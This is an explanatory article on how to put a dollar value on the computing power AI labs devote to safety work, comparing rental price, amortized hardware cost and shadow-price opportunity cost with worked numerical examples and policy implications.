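# How to price the computing power AI labs spend on safety: market price, hardware cost or opportunity cost

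## What safety compute is and the three prices put on it

Safety compute is the computing power an AI lab uses for work meant to make its AI systems less likely to cause harm. That work runs on the same specialised chips that train the lab's models and serve its customers. Expressing safety compute in dollars requires choosing a price for an hour of chip time. The price can be based on what the hour would cost to rent (market price), what the hardware cost to buy (hardware cost), or the value of what the lab could otherwise have done with the hour (opportunity cost).

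A safety team that runs 1,000 chips day and night for a 30-day month uses 720,000 chip-hours. The lab can price those hours in three ways, shown here with invented round numbers. The market price is what a cloud provider charges for such a chip. At $3 an hour, the month costs $2.16 million. The hardware cost is what the lab paid for the chips and their servers, divided by the hours the machines will last. At $2 an hour, the month costs $1.44 million. The opportunity cost is what the lab gave up by not using the chips for something else. If the product group had customers waiting and would have made a $10 profit on each chip-hour, the month costs $7.2 million. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the opportunity cost is close to zero.

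The accountants agree on every fact about the month. They disagree about what "cost" means, and the right meaning depends on who is asking.

### Who asks for the figure

Journalists usually want one number that readers can take in at a glance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), for example, reduces a company's account of a single week to a percentage. A percentage of chip-hours is convenient because it needs no price, but readers cannot tell from it how much money is at stake, and converting it into dollars requires choosing a price.

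*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes, among other US laws, a minimum share of compute for safety research, verified by outside auditors working inside the companies. The think tank IFP would instead give companies incentives to move compute out of the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and into serving users or making that research safer. Legislators can set a minimum share in chip-hours without putting a price on compute. But to set the size of a payment or penalty, the government has to know what moving the compute costs the company, which is the third accountant's question.

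Some of the data needed for such checks already exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to publish how it divides its compute. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it is doing so to give the public, third parties and governments better visibility. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company also considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

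Investors gained a stronger interest in the cost of safety compute in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers stock in a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Prospective shareholders can reasonably ask how much this balancing costs, and compute is the obvious place to look. It is Anthropic's largest operating expense, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and the company told investors that it is working to raise its revenue per dollar of compute. Chips used for safety work bring in no revenue directly, so they lower that ratio. But shareholders also have a reason to want this spending. *Anthropic's S-1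 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of its own technology.

Safety advocates read the same documents for signs that a lab is giving something up for safety. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". A hardware bill is weak evidence to such a reader, because a lab that gives its safety team old chips nobody else wanted still has a bill to show but has given up very little.

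The lab's own managers have the most practical need, since they decide whose jobs run next week. To rank two jobs, they need to know what each would produce with the same computing time. The lab has already bought the chips or contracted for them, and neither the purchase price nor the current rental rate helps with that ranking.

### Chips, hours and uses

Compute is measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip Nvidia sells, but people in the field also use the term loosely for Google's and Amazon's AI chips. A new chip does far more in an hour than an old one, so even the 720,000 hours in the opening case mean little unless we know which chip was used. To compare chips, analysts often convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs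 don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), for example, converts the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100s. The rated speed is a peak, and Epoch AI cautions that actual performance may vary.

Labs use these hours for training and inference. In training, the chips adjust a model's internal numbers, first so that it predicts text well (pretraining) and then so that it does well on scored tasks (reinforcement learning). Inference means running the trained model, for customers or for the lab's own staff.

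Capability research and safety research both use the two operations, so an observer who saw only the chips would have trouble telling their experiments apart. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes them by purpose. Capability research aims for a more powerful model or a better way of building one, and safety research aims for a model that does less damage. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a plan for making labs disclose their compute use, gives a fuller list of capability work: experiments on algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of training data, the training runs themselves, and any inference by staff or AI agents that supports these. The AI Futures Project points out that some safety work needs a lot of compute in advance, for experiments, and other safety work needs it while a model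 is running, for example to monitor it more closely.

### The three prices

The rental price is what a cloud provider charges for a GPU-hour, on the spot market or under contract. Its advantages are that outsiders can look it up and that a university group or nonprofit would have to pay it to do the same work. A big lab may pay a quite different rate under its own agreements, called its contract cost.

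The amortized hardware cost is the purchase cost of chips and servers spread over the hours of their useful life. Its advantages are that it is based on money actually spent and does not rise and fall with rental prices.

The opportunity cost is the value of the best other use a lab gives up when it spends compute on safety. It is the only one of the three prices that measures what the lab gave up, but the lab has to estimate it because it doesn't appear on any invoice.

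Labs tend to use different prices, partly out of habit and partly because some rent their chips and others own them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. The same safety project would therefore appear as a rental bill at Anthropic and as depreciation at Google, and a journalist who compared the two dollar figures might not notice that they were different kinds of price.

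Some deals fall between renting chips and buying them. In a separate analysis of how AI companies finance their chips, Epoch AI describes a five-year lease that gives Anthropic the use of racks of Google-designed chips. A company created for the deal borrows from investors to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt with interest. Anthropic's contract cost is therefore probably closer to the hardware cost than to the market rent in year four.

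The third accountant's answer, unlike the other two, depends on whether the lab can get more chips. If the lab could rent another 1,000 chips at $3 an hour each whenever it liked, each chip the safety team used would cost it only $3 an hour, because the product group could serve its waiting customers on the rented chips. The $10 figure matters only when the lab can't get extra chips. Economists use the term "shadow price" for what one more GPU-hour would be worth to a lab whose total is fixed for now, and it can be well above the rental price.

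### Why labs run short

Labs have to order chips long before they know what customers will want. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a lab that buys too much capacity erodes its margins, while one that buys too little cannot meet demand and loses customers to rivals. Forlini reports that the contracts in Anthropic's October filing include deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to twenty years, plus further capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Installation adds more time after delivery. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware, according to Epoch AI, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year.

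Demand can change faster than any of this. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that rapid growth was "the reason we have had difficulties with compute" (Fortune, 2026). The Information found that Claude's uptime had slipped because Anthropic's server capacity was not keeping up with demand.

The world had not run out of chips, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only about 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A lab in enough of a hurry can also get more. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, the equivalent of some 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI, possibly at a large premium. A lab's total compute seems close to fixed over a few weeks but expandable over a year or two if the lab pays enough. The opportunity cost of compute may therefore be much higher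 for next Monday than for next year's budget.

Within the fixed total, everything competes. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" (fungible meaning that any part can stand in for any other), which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan, who quotes the phrase from the company's filing, adds that by Anthropic's own account demand has historically exceeded capacity. His model reduces the situation to one line of arithmetic:

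x + s + i = 1

Let x be the share of compute used for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for serving customers (inference). If s rises by one percentage point, x and i together must fall by one. A lab can cut inference, which makes service slower or scarcer for customers, or cut capability research, which slows its progress. The opportunity cost of safety compute is the value of the inference or capability research the lab gives up.

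The equation simplifies real pools, where some chips suit only certain jobs and some sit idle. Anthropic warned investors that if its needs change, it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them. Chips that cannot do the alternative job have a low opportunity cost, however much they cost to rent. Dean and Larsen also have a separate category for idle compute, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. A safety team that could run its jobs on spare machines and return them on request would take almost no compute from other teams.

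### Where safety work ends

People often disagree about which computing hours were spent on safety, though all of the above assumes they agree. The clearest trouble is in the reinforcement learning stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and a better product, so a lab that wants to look generous can count the whole stage as safety, while a sceptic can count none of it.

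Monitoring raises the same difficulty. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that such checks use a good deal of compute. It is debatable whether that compute belongs in the safety budget or is an ordinary cost of running a powerful model, like the guards at a bank. Dean and Larsen put the classifiers that detect misuse in a separate category.

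For research, they propose a strict rule that counts any work that advances capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they are mainly worried about a lab hiding capability research under a safety label, and a strict rule is useful against that. The rule also shrinks the safety figure, perhaps unfairly, since legitimate safety research can advance capabilities too.

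The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety workloads from capability workloads, because the companies know more than the regulator does and most research is probably a mixture. It proposes that labs publish the code and results of whatever they count toward the safety minimum. A company that included capability research would then pay for all of the compute and share the findings with its competitors. The group concedes that a lab might keep its best production code out of its safety experiments to stop it leaking, which would make the experiments less relevant.

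The rule for what counts as safety compute can change the bill as much as the choice of price. Suppose the team in the opening case spent half its month on training that made a model both safer and more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, those 360,000 GPU-hours don't count as safety compute, and the first accountant's figure drops from $2.16 million to $1.08 million. The third accountant's $10 an hour can also be too high for this kind of mixed work. If customers will pay more for the resulting model, the lab recovers part of what it gave up, so the full $10 overstates its loss. The size of the overstatement is hard to estimate because the lab would have to trace extra sales back to a single training job.

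## What price theory says about scarce compute

Economists can value an hour of a lab's chips without knowing what the lab paid for them. They need to know the marginal value of compute, which is what the last hour adds in each use. They normally assume that marginal value falls as a use gets more chips, which seems reasonable for AI labs because a lab serves its best-paying customers first and its researchers run their most promising experiments first. Gan, for instance, assumes that a lab that halves its compute for capability research still advances at about 71 percent of its old pace, so the second half of the chips adds much less than the first.

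### Dividing a fixed number of chips

Take an invented lab with 100,000 chips. Let i, x and s now count thousands of chips instead of shares. Suppose the last chip in each use is worth this much per hour to the lab, after electricity and other running costs but before any charge for the chip itself:

- customers: $37 − 0.5i
- capability research: $30 − 0.5x
- safety research: $13 − 0.5s

No real lab has formulas like these, and the safety line would be the hardest to fill in. It stands for what the work is worth to the lab's managers, whether because they worry about accidents, regulators or the company's reputation.

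Say the managers begin with 60,000 chips on customers, 36,000 on capability research and 4,000 on safety. The last chip is then worth $7 an hour with customers, $12 in capability research and $11 in safety. Moving one chip from customers to capability research loses $7 an hour and gains $12, so the managers should move it, and then look at the next one. Each move narrows the gap. The gains run out at 54,000, 40,000 and 6,000 chips, where the last hour is worth $10 in every use. In general, the best split satisfies

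V′(i) = V′(x) = V′(s) = λ, with i + x + s = K

where V′ is the marginal value of each use and K is the total number of chips. The common value λ (lambda) is the shadow price, since one more chip would add $10 an hour wherever the managers put it. There is a quicker way to find it. At a given λ, customers take 74 − 2λ thousand chips, capability research 60 − 2λ and safety 26 − 2λ. Together they take 160 − 6λ, and this equals 100 when λ is 10.

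The marginal value of a chip can be far below the average. In this example, the 54,000 chips that serve customers are worth an average of $23.50 an hour each, because the first chips go to customers who will pay a great deal, but the last chip is worth only $10. Dividing a lab's customer revenue by its GPU-hours gives an average like this, which will usually overstate what the lab would lose by moving a few chips.

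Real managers won't hit the best split exactly, partly because switching chips between uses is costly. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, models a company that serves several AI models from one shared fleet. Switching a chip from one model to another means loading tens to hundreds of gigabytes of data, which takes seconds to minutes. Zhu proves that the company should switch a chip only if the gain exceeds the cost of switching it there and back, so only lasting shifts in demand justify a switch. Marginal values in different uses can therefore differ somewhat even in a well-run lab.

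Using a chip for safety has an opportunity cost even when a lab divides its chips badly. In the 60,000, 36,000 and 4,000 split, a chip that goes to safety could have been worth $12 in capability research, so its opportunity cost is $12 even if the managers actually took it from customers.

### When the lab can get more chips

If the lab can rent as many extra chips as it likes at $3 an hour each and return them at will, it will rent more when λ is $10, because each extra chip-hour brings a net gain of $7. Renting more lowers λ, and the lab stops at 142,000 chips, where the shadow price λ equals the $3 rental price. Beyond that point, it would save money by returning chips.

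At λ = $3 the managers also want 20,000 chips on safety, about 14 percent of the total, up from 6 percent. Their concern for safety hasn't changed, but many safety projects that weren't worth $10 an hour are worth $3.

A lab can rent as many chips as it likes at the market rate only if its own orders don't move that rate. A very large buyer may push up the rate on all the chips it rents, and then an extra hour costs it more than the rate on the invoice.

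Some research assumes that firms can buy as much compute as they want at the market price. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labs can substitute compute for human researchers, using the spending of AI firms from 2014 to 2024. It assumes each firm chooses the cheapest mix of research compute and staff at given prices, and looks at how the mix changes when the relative price changes. If some of those firms were short of chips, an hour of compute was worth more to them than the price in the data, and the estimate would be off by an amount that is hard to judge from outside.

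#### Waiting for delivery

Suppose instead that the lab orders 42,000 chips at $3 an hour and they arrive in nine months. Until then it has 100,000 chips and λ stays at $10, dropping to $3 on delivery. The 720,000-hour safety project from the opening case would cost the lab $7.2 million in lost work if it ran this month and $2.16 million if it ran after delivery, even though the contract price is $3 throughout.

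The shadow price cannot exceed the price of whatever extra capacity the lab can get quickly. If a competitor would lease it chips today at $6 an hour, the lab would take 24,000 and λ would settle at $6. Anthropic's deal for xAI's data centre looks like a purchase of this kind. If Anthropic paid a large premium, that is evidence that its shadow price was well above the ordinary rent.

Electricity can make the wait much longer than the chip order alone would. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares ways of powering new sites in the United States, where connecting to the grid may take four years in congested regions. It values the delayed computing at the spot rental price of an H100, $2.40 an hour, and describes this as probably a lower bound for specialised labs whose chips all run research and training. This is consistent with the derivation above for a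 lab that can't get more chips, but the paper doesn't estimate how far above $2.40 the true figure is.

#### Too many chips

The shadow price can also fall below the purchase price. Suppose the lab overestimated demand and signed contracts it can't cancel for 154,000 chips at $3 an hour. If it divides them all optimally among the three uses, the last chip-hour is worth only $1. If it can sublet at $2, it will rent out 6,000 chips and λ will rise to $2. If the contracts forbid subletting, λ stays at $1, and it would be zero if the lab had 160,000 chips or more.

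In that situation, a safety project worth $2 an hour to the managers should go ahead, even though the lab pays $3 for each hour. Running only jobs that are worth what the chips cost would leave machines idle.

### Money already spent

The lab should ignore the $3 because it owes that money whatever it does with the chips. Economists call this a sunk cost. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to leave sunk costs out of their appraisals. It adds that they should still count the opportunity cost of using things the government has already paid for, since it might sell them or use them for something else.

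Using chips a company already owns is free only if nobody else wants them. A manager who treats safety work on those chips as free because the company has already paid for them may therefore underestimate its cost. A manager who refuses a safety team an idle machine because it cost $30,000 overestimates the cost, since that money is spent whether or not the team uses the machine.

Whether a cost is sunk depends on the contract. A lab that rents by the hour and can stop at any time has sunk nothing, so the rent is a true cost of each further hour, while a lab with a five-year lease has sunk nearly all of its rent. Zhu's model likewise leaves the fleet's cost out of the company's profit for a 15-minute period, because the company owns or leases its chips for much longer than that. The chips' scarcity enters the calculation only as a shadow price on the limited size of the fleet.

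### Next week's price and next year's

A lab can still avoid the price of chips it has not yet committed to buy, so a manager planning a safety programme for the year after next should count that price. Once the lab commits, the price is sunk. Opportunity cost therefore suits short-run questions and the price of new capacity suits long-run ones.

The two prices also tend to converge over time. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* describes computer systems whose programs buy processor time from the machines' owners with real money. If the average price stayed much higher than the cost of adding processors, the owners would profit by adding some, and if it stayed much lower, they would remove some and sell them. Over the long term, the price should therefore track the market price of more processors. From moment to moment it has to move with demand, and the paper suggests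 auctioning each slice of time to the highest bidder. The argument assumes that owners are alert and free to add machines. AI labs may be alert, but they wait years for power connections, so this adjustment takes a long time.

The long-run price of using a chip for a year depends on the cost of capital, the failure rate and the expected price of next year's chips, so it isn't simply the purchase price divided by the years the chip lasts. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 now, the lab expects an equally fast one to cost $24,000 next year, capital costs 10 percent a year, and a tenth of the chips fail each year. The lab can have one extra chip this year, and the same number as before in later years, by buying one more now and 0.9 fewer next year. Measured at the end of the year, this costs $30,000 × 1.1 − 0.9 × $24,000 = $11,400, or about $1.30 for each of the year's 8,760 hours, before power and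 buildings. If the lab expected the price to drop to $18,000, an hour would cost about $1.92, because buying early would mean missing a bigger discount.

The calculation works only if the lab would buy chips next year anyway. A shrinking lab has no order next year that it could reduce, so it is stuck with the extra chip for the rest of the chip's life.

The right internal price also depends on how much capacity a firm has to buy at a time. *Internal Pricing and Cost Allocation in a Model of Multiproduct Competition* examines what a firm should charge its own profit centres for capacity that it can buy only in fixed steps. When the steps are small, the cost of a unit of capacity is a good approximation to the right price. When they are large, the right price is zero, and in between the relationship is quite irregular. Labs buy in very large steps, sometimes a whole data centre at a time. After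 a big delivery, a lab may have spare capacity and a shadow price near zero, but a few months later it may be short again, so an average price for the year would not fit either period very well.

The cost of requiring labs to do more safety work depends on how much notice they get, even when the number of GPU-hours is the same. If the requirement takes effect next month, a lab has to take chips from other uses at the short-run shadow price. With two years' notice, it can order extra chips, and the requirement costs roughly the price of new capacity.

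### Charging teams inside a company

Companies faced this problem long before AI labs did. When one division makes engines and another puts them into cars, head office has to set a transfer price, which is the amount the second division pays the first. No money leaves the company, but managers will ask for more engines at a low price than at a high one.

Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956) gives the standard answer to what a company should charge when one division supplies another. As Stanford GSB (2004) summarises it, the company does best if it charges the market price or, failing that, what it costs the supplying division to make one more item. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006) report near-unanimous agreement among researchers on the market price, provided the outside market is competitive. In such a market the division could sell the item to outsiders, so using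 it inside the company means giving up that sale.

Rented chips fit Hirshleifer's first case when a lab can rent more, or rent out its own, at the going rate, but not when it is waiting for a delivery. If the invented lab charged its teams a hardware cost of $1.50 an hour, they would ask for 151,000 chips when it has 100,000. At the $3 rental price they would ask for 142,000. In both cases head office would have to ration chips some other way, such as by queues, quotas or arguments between executives. At $15 the safety team would ask for nothing and the other two groups for 74,000, leaving 26,000 idle. Requests match the supply only at $10. The right internal price for a scarce chip is therefore λ, which is the marginal cost in Hirshleifer's second case once that cost includes the work another team has to give up.

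Head office can't easily find λ because it doesn't know what each team's last hour of compute is worth. Stanford GSB lists this limited knowledge among the complications that Hirshleifer's rule leaves out. Team leaders know roughly what that hour is worth, but they have an incentive to exaggerate if asked.

An auction is one way around this, and Google has tried it. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments, run well before the paper was posted online, in which Google's engineering teams received budget dollars and bid for processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters of machines. The opening price for each resource was its cost times a factor that depended on how full the cluster was. Under one of the formulas, the factor ran from about 0.4 for an empty cluster to 2.7 for a full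 one. Software then raised the price of any resource for which demand exceeded supply, until no resource was short.

After an early auction, prices rose above the old fixed price in crowded clusters and fell below it in emptier ones. Many teams moved to the cheaper clusters. Others paid a large premium to stay because rewriting their software for another location would have cost more. Stokely and colleagues point out that without the market, the company would have had to make these choices centrally, with poor knowledge of each team's engineering costs. They had run only six auctions at the time of writing, all for ordinary computers, so the results show that a company can discover its internal prices but not what those prices would be for AI chips.

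An auction also measures what each team is willing to pay out of the budget it has. If management gives the safety team a small budget, other teams will outbid it for most of the chips, and the price will mainly reflect what those teams think an hour is worth. That price is still a fair measure of what the lab gives up when safety work uses an hour, but an outsider can learn little from it about whether the safety budget is large enough.

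### A government's shadow price

Governments use shadow prices to judge public projects. Drèze and Stern (1990), in *Policy Reform, Shadow Prices, and Market Prices*, define the shadow price of a good as the increase in social welfare from one more unit of it. A small project that makes a profit at these prices raises social welfare, and they argue that no other definition gives prices with this property. λ has the same form, with what the lab's managers want in place of social welfare.

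Changing the objective can change the price considerably. Drèze and Stern list things that make market prices a poor guide to social value, including taxes, controlled quantities, a small number of dominant sellers and harms to third parties. They also include an unfair distribution of income, which they say economists often gloss over. Under the Green Book, officials start from market prices and use other methods where the market isn't working well.

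For AI chips, the obvious starting point would be the rental price, adjusted for whatever margin the cloud companies can charge. Adjusting for harm to third parties is much harder. A lab counts slower capability research as a loss, but people dispute whether society should count it the same way. In Drèze and Stern's framework, two people who agree on the number of GPU-hours and their rental price can still arrive at different shadow prices, because they disagree about what an extra hour of capability research does for the world.

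Shadow prices depend on what the decision-maker can control. An official who can change taxes faces different consequences from one who must take taxes as given. In a lab, a team leader who must work within the month's fixed supply faces the $10 price, while an executive signing contracts for the year after next can plan around $3.

### When the price cancels out

Many questions about safety spending need no price at all. Let H be the number of hours in the period and p the price per GPU-hour. Safety's share of the compute budget is

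(s × H × p) / (K × H × p) = s / K

The price cancels when safety compute is measured as a share of total compute, because it multiplies both amounts. A lab that uses 6 percent of its chip-hours for safety spends 6 percent of its compute budget on safety, whether an hour is priced at $1.50 or $10. Drèze and Stern make the general point that only relative shadow prices matter, because multiplying all of them by the same number changes no decision.

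The cancellation fails once the budget includes anything besides compute. Suppose the lab with 100,000 chips uses 6,000 of them for safety all year and also spends $2 billion on staff, including $200 million on safety staff. The lab uses 876 million chip-hours in total, of which 52.56 million go to safety.

| Price per GPU-hour | Safety compute | All compute | Safety compute and staff | All compute and staff | Safety's share of total |
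|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $79m | $1.31bn | $279m | $3.31bn | 8.4% |
| $3 | $158m | $2.63bn | $358m | $4.63bn | 7.7% |
| $10 | $526m | $8.76bn | $726m | $10.76bn | 6.7% |

The dollar value of safety compute rises in proportion to the price of compute, while safety's share of total spending on compute and staff falls. That share is the average of safety's 6 percent of compute and its 10 percent of staff spending, weighted by how much the lab spends on each. A higher price gives compute more weight and moves the average towards 6 percent. At any price, the share stays between 6 and 10 percent.

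A lab with the opposite mix would see the opposite effect. If safety staff cost only $60 million, or 3 percent of the staff budget, safety's share of the total would rise from 4.2 percent at $1.50 an hour to 5.4 percent at $10. Both prices are defensible, so a lab could choose the one that made its safety spending look more generous.

The bottom row is also inconsistent, because it prices chips at what they could have produced elsewhere but people at what they are paid. Good researchers are scarce too, and a safety researcher might have been worth several times their salary to the capability teams. Suppose staff time, like compute in the bottom row, is worth 10/3 of its market price. Safety's share then returns to 7.7 percent, the same as when both are valued at market prices. The low figure of 6.7 percent therefore comes largely from treating compute as scarce and people as plentiful. That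 may be right in some labs, but anyone who assumes it should justify it.

### Old chips and night-time hours

The price also doesn't cancel out when different GPU-hours have different prices. Suppose half of the lab's 100,000 chips are new and worth $5 an hour, and half are old and worth $1. A safety team with 6,000 chips has 6 percent of the GPU-hours, but it has 2 percent of the value of the lab's compute if its chips are all old and 10 percent if they are all new.

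Old chips have a lower shadow price because other teams have less use for them. They do less work per hour, and some can't run the largest models quickly enough for customers. Converting GPU-hours into H100-equivalents corrects for the difference in speed, but not for other reasons an old chip may be unwanted, such as its power use. In Zhu's model, electricity has its own shadow price whenever the site's power limit binds. On such a site, an old chip uses power that a newer one could put to better use, so its net value to the lab might be negative, even if a safety team runs it.

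Time of day has a similar effect. Chip-hours can't be stored, so an unused hour at four in the morning is lost. Zhu reports that on one public inference marketplace, the busiest hour of the day has 2.6 times the traffic of the quietest. A company that buys just enough chips for the busiest hour would use 69 percent of them on average.

He then calculates the shadow price for each hour of a simulated Monday on a fleet that serves three models. It is zero for 20 hours and positive for four hours in the evening, when it peaks at $1.51 per chip-hour, so the average over the day is at most about 25 cents. A safety team could work on that fleet around the clock at very little cost to the company, and if it paused during those four hours, it would cost only electricity.

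The company Zhu describes only sells inference. A frontier lab can also use the quiet hours for research, so its night-time price for compute can't fall below the value of the least valuable experiment it would run then. How much cheaper compute is at night depends on how much research is waiting to run.

Jobs that can wait should get a lower price in either case. Zhu proves that the relevant cost of a job with a deadline is the cost of the cheapest capacity available before the deadline, plus a small cost of waiting. In one of his simulations, for a day of heavy demand, the best peak-hour price for work due within 15 minutes is 78 percent of the price customers pay for immediate answers. With a four-hour deadline, it is 53 percent. Safety teams have a lot of work that could wait until morning, such as running a model through thousands of test questions. Monitoring a model while customers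 use it can't wait, and the computing hours it uses cost most when the fleet is busiest. A sudden rush of customers for one model also raises the cost for everyone else. When Zhu increases the largest model's traffic by half at the peak hour, the best price for deferrable work on the two smaller models rises 31 percent.

### Large moves

A shadow price is the value of one more hour of compute, so multiplying it by a large number of hours misstates their total value. Drèze and Stern stress that shadow prices are suitable only for small projects, because a large project changes the prices.

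Suppose a law makes the hypothetical lab raise its safety compute from 6,000 to 20,000 chips while its total stays at 100,000. The cheapest way is to take 7,000 chips from customers and 7,000 from capability research. This raises the value of the last GPU-hour in each use from $10 to $13.50, so the lab loses an average of $11.75 per hour moved. The 14,000 chips supply 122.6 million GPU-hours a year, so the annual loss is $1.44 billion. Valuing every hour at $10 would give $1.23 billion, and using the $3 rental price would give $368 million. If the lab took all 14,000 chips from customers, the value of the last hour there would rise to $17 and the loss would be $1.66 billion.

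How much this correction matters depends on the steepness of the curve, which nobody outside a lab knows. Gan's baseline uses a square-root rule for the value of customer services. Under that rule, cutting customers from 45 to 31 percent of compute raises the value of their last hour by only about 20 percent. In the invented lab, a move of the same 14 points raises it by 70 percent.

The $1.44 billion is the value of the work given up, but the managers also value the extra safety work they get in return. They value the first extra hour at $10 and the last at $3, or $6.50 on average. Subtracting this leaves a net loss of about $644 million a year, which is what a government would have to pay to leave the lab no worse off. Moving the first few chips costs the lab almost nothing on balance, because before the move the last hour was worth $10 in either use. A small increase in safety work is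 therefore cheap for a lab that has divided its chips well, but the net cost grows faster than the number of chips moved.

Applying the same curve slightly lowers the estimated cost of the lab's existing safety work. If the managers closed the safety team and gave its 6,000 chips to the other two groups, the value of the last chip-hour there would fall from $10 to $8.50. The work the lab gives up for safety is therefore worth $9.25 per chip-hour on average, or about $486 million for the year, some $40 million less than the $526 million in the table.

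## Hardware-cost models and rental-price records

Outsiders can't see a lab's shadow price, but they can find out roughly what its chips cost to buy and what similar chips cost to rent. Dollar figures for AI compute usually start from one of these. Both leave the estimator many choices, which in 2026 could put the cost of an hour on an Nvidia H100 anywhere from about 40 cents to nearly $6.

### Turning a purchase price into an hourly cost

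In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) worked out the method for estimating amortized hardware cost. They applied it to 41 AI models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. Few developers publish their training costs, so the researchers collected chip prices and estimated how much of the hardware's value each training run used up.

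A chip loses value mainly because newer chips do more work per dollar. That improvement had been running at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and Cottier and colleagues assume that old chips lose value at the same pace. After each year a chip is then worth 10^−0.14, or about 72 percent, of what it was worth before. The researchers first work out the chip's value when the training run begins:

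value at start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

They then charge the run for the value its chips lose while it lasts:

cost of run ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

If a chip kept losing value as fast as on its first day, it would lose 0.14 × ln 10, or about 0.322, of its value in a year. With 8,760 hours in a year, a new $30,000 chip therefore costs $30,000 × 0.322 ÷ 8,760, or about $1.10 an hour.

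Company accountants often use a simpler rule, straight-line depreciation, which spreads the price evenly over a fixed life. Over five years, or 43,800 hours, the same chip costs $0.68 an hour.

| Age of chip | Value under the 0.14 rule | Cost per hour under the 0.14 rule | Cost per hour, five-year straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $30,000 | $1.10 | $0.68 |
| 1 year | $21,700 | $0.80 | $0.68 |
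| 2 years | $15,700 | $0.58 | $0.68 |
| 3 years | $11,400 | $0.42 | $0.68 |
| 4 years | $8,300 | $0.30 | $0.68 |
| 5 years | $6,000 | $0.22 | $0 |

The 720,000-hour safety project from the opening case would cost $795,000 on new chips under the 0.14 rule and $493,000 under the straight-line rule. On five-year-old chips, it would cost $159,000 under the 0.14 rule and nothing under the straight-line rule, because the chips are already fully depreciated, even though other teams might still want to use them.

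The formula is an approximation that works well for short runs. Over a whole year, a new chip loses 28 percent of its value, not the 32 percent the formula gives, so a safety team that kept the chip all year would use up about $8,270 of its value, or 94 cents an hour. Cottier and colleagues note that this difference is small compared with their other uncertainties.

#### Servers, networks and electricity

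A chip needs a server and a network connecting it to other chips. In July 2026 a single H100 card cost $25,000 to $35,000 before the server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a price guide from a company that also rents out GPUs. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a card by 1.64 to include the server, a factor they got by comparing the prices of three older Nvidia chips with those of their servers. They then multiply by 1.23 for the network between servers, assuming that networking makes up 19 percent of a cluster's cost. If the $30,000 in the example buys only the card, the full cost is about $60,500 per chip and the hourly cost of a new one is $2.23, about twice the first answer. One published breakdown of an H100 server implies a server factor of about 1.4, which would make the hourly cost $1.90.

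Electricity adds less. Cottier and colleagues multiply the server's rated power by the fraction that the chips typically draw (75 percent for GPUs), an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity. If each chip's share of the server's rated power is 1.3 kilowatts, cooling and distribution add 10 percent, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip uses about 9 cents of electricity per hour. Across the models in their study, energy averaged 9 percent of the total cost, compared with 44 percent for the chips, 29 percent for the rest of the server and 17 percent for the network.

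The method is weakest for Google's own TPU chips. Google did not sell them when the study came out, so Cottier and colleagues had no purchase prices. For the TPU v4, they estimate that each chip cost $2,203 to manufacture and that a GPU of equal performance would have cost $12,119. They use the geometric mean, about $5,200. The low figure excludes Google's design costs, and the high one includes a GPU seller's profit margin. An hour of safety work on a new TPU v4 would cost between 8 and 45 cents, excluding the server and network. Without a sale price, outsiders could not narrow that range much.

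#### The cluster and the run

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortized cost of the training run was $40 million, including electricity. The run took up a small part of the hardware's life, and OpenAI could use the chips for other work afterwards. The amortized cost is therefore a better measure of what the run used up, though the acquisition cost is a good measure of what a newcomer would have to raise before it could train such a model.

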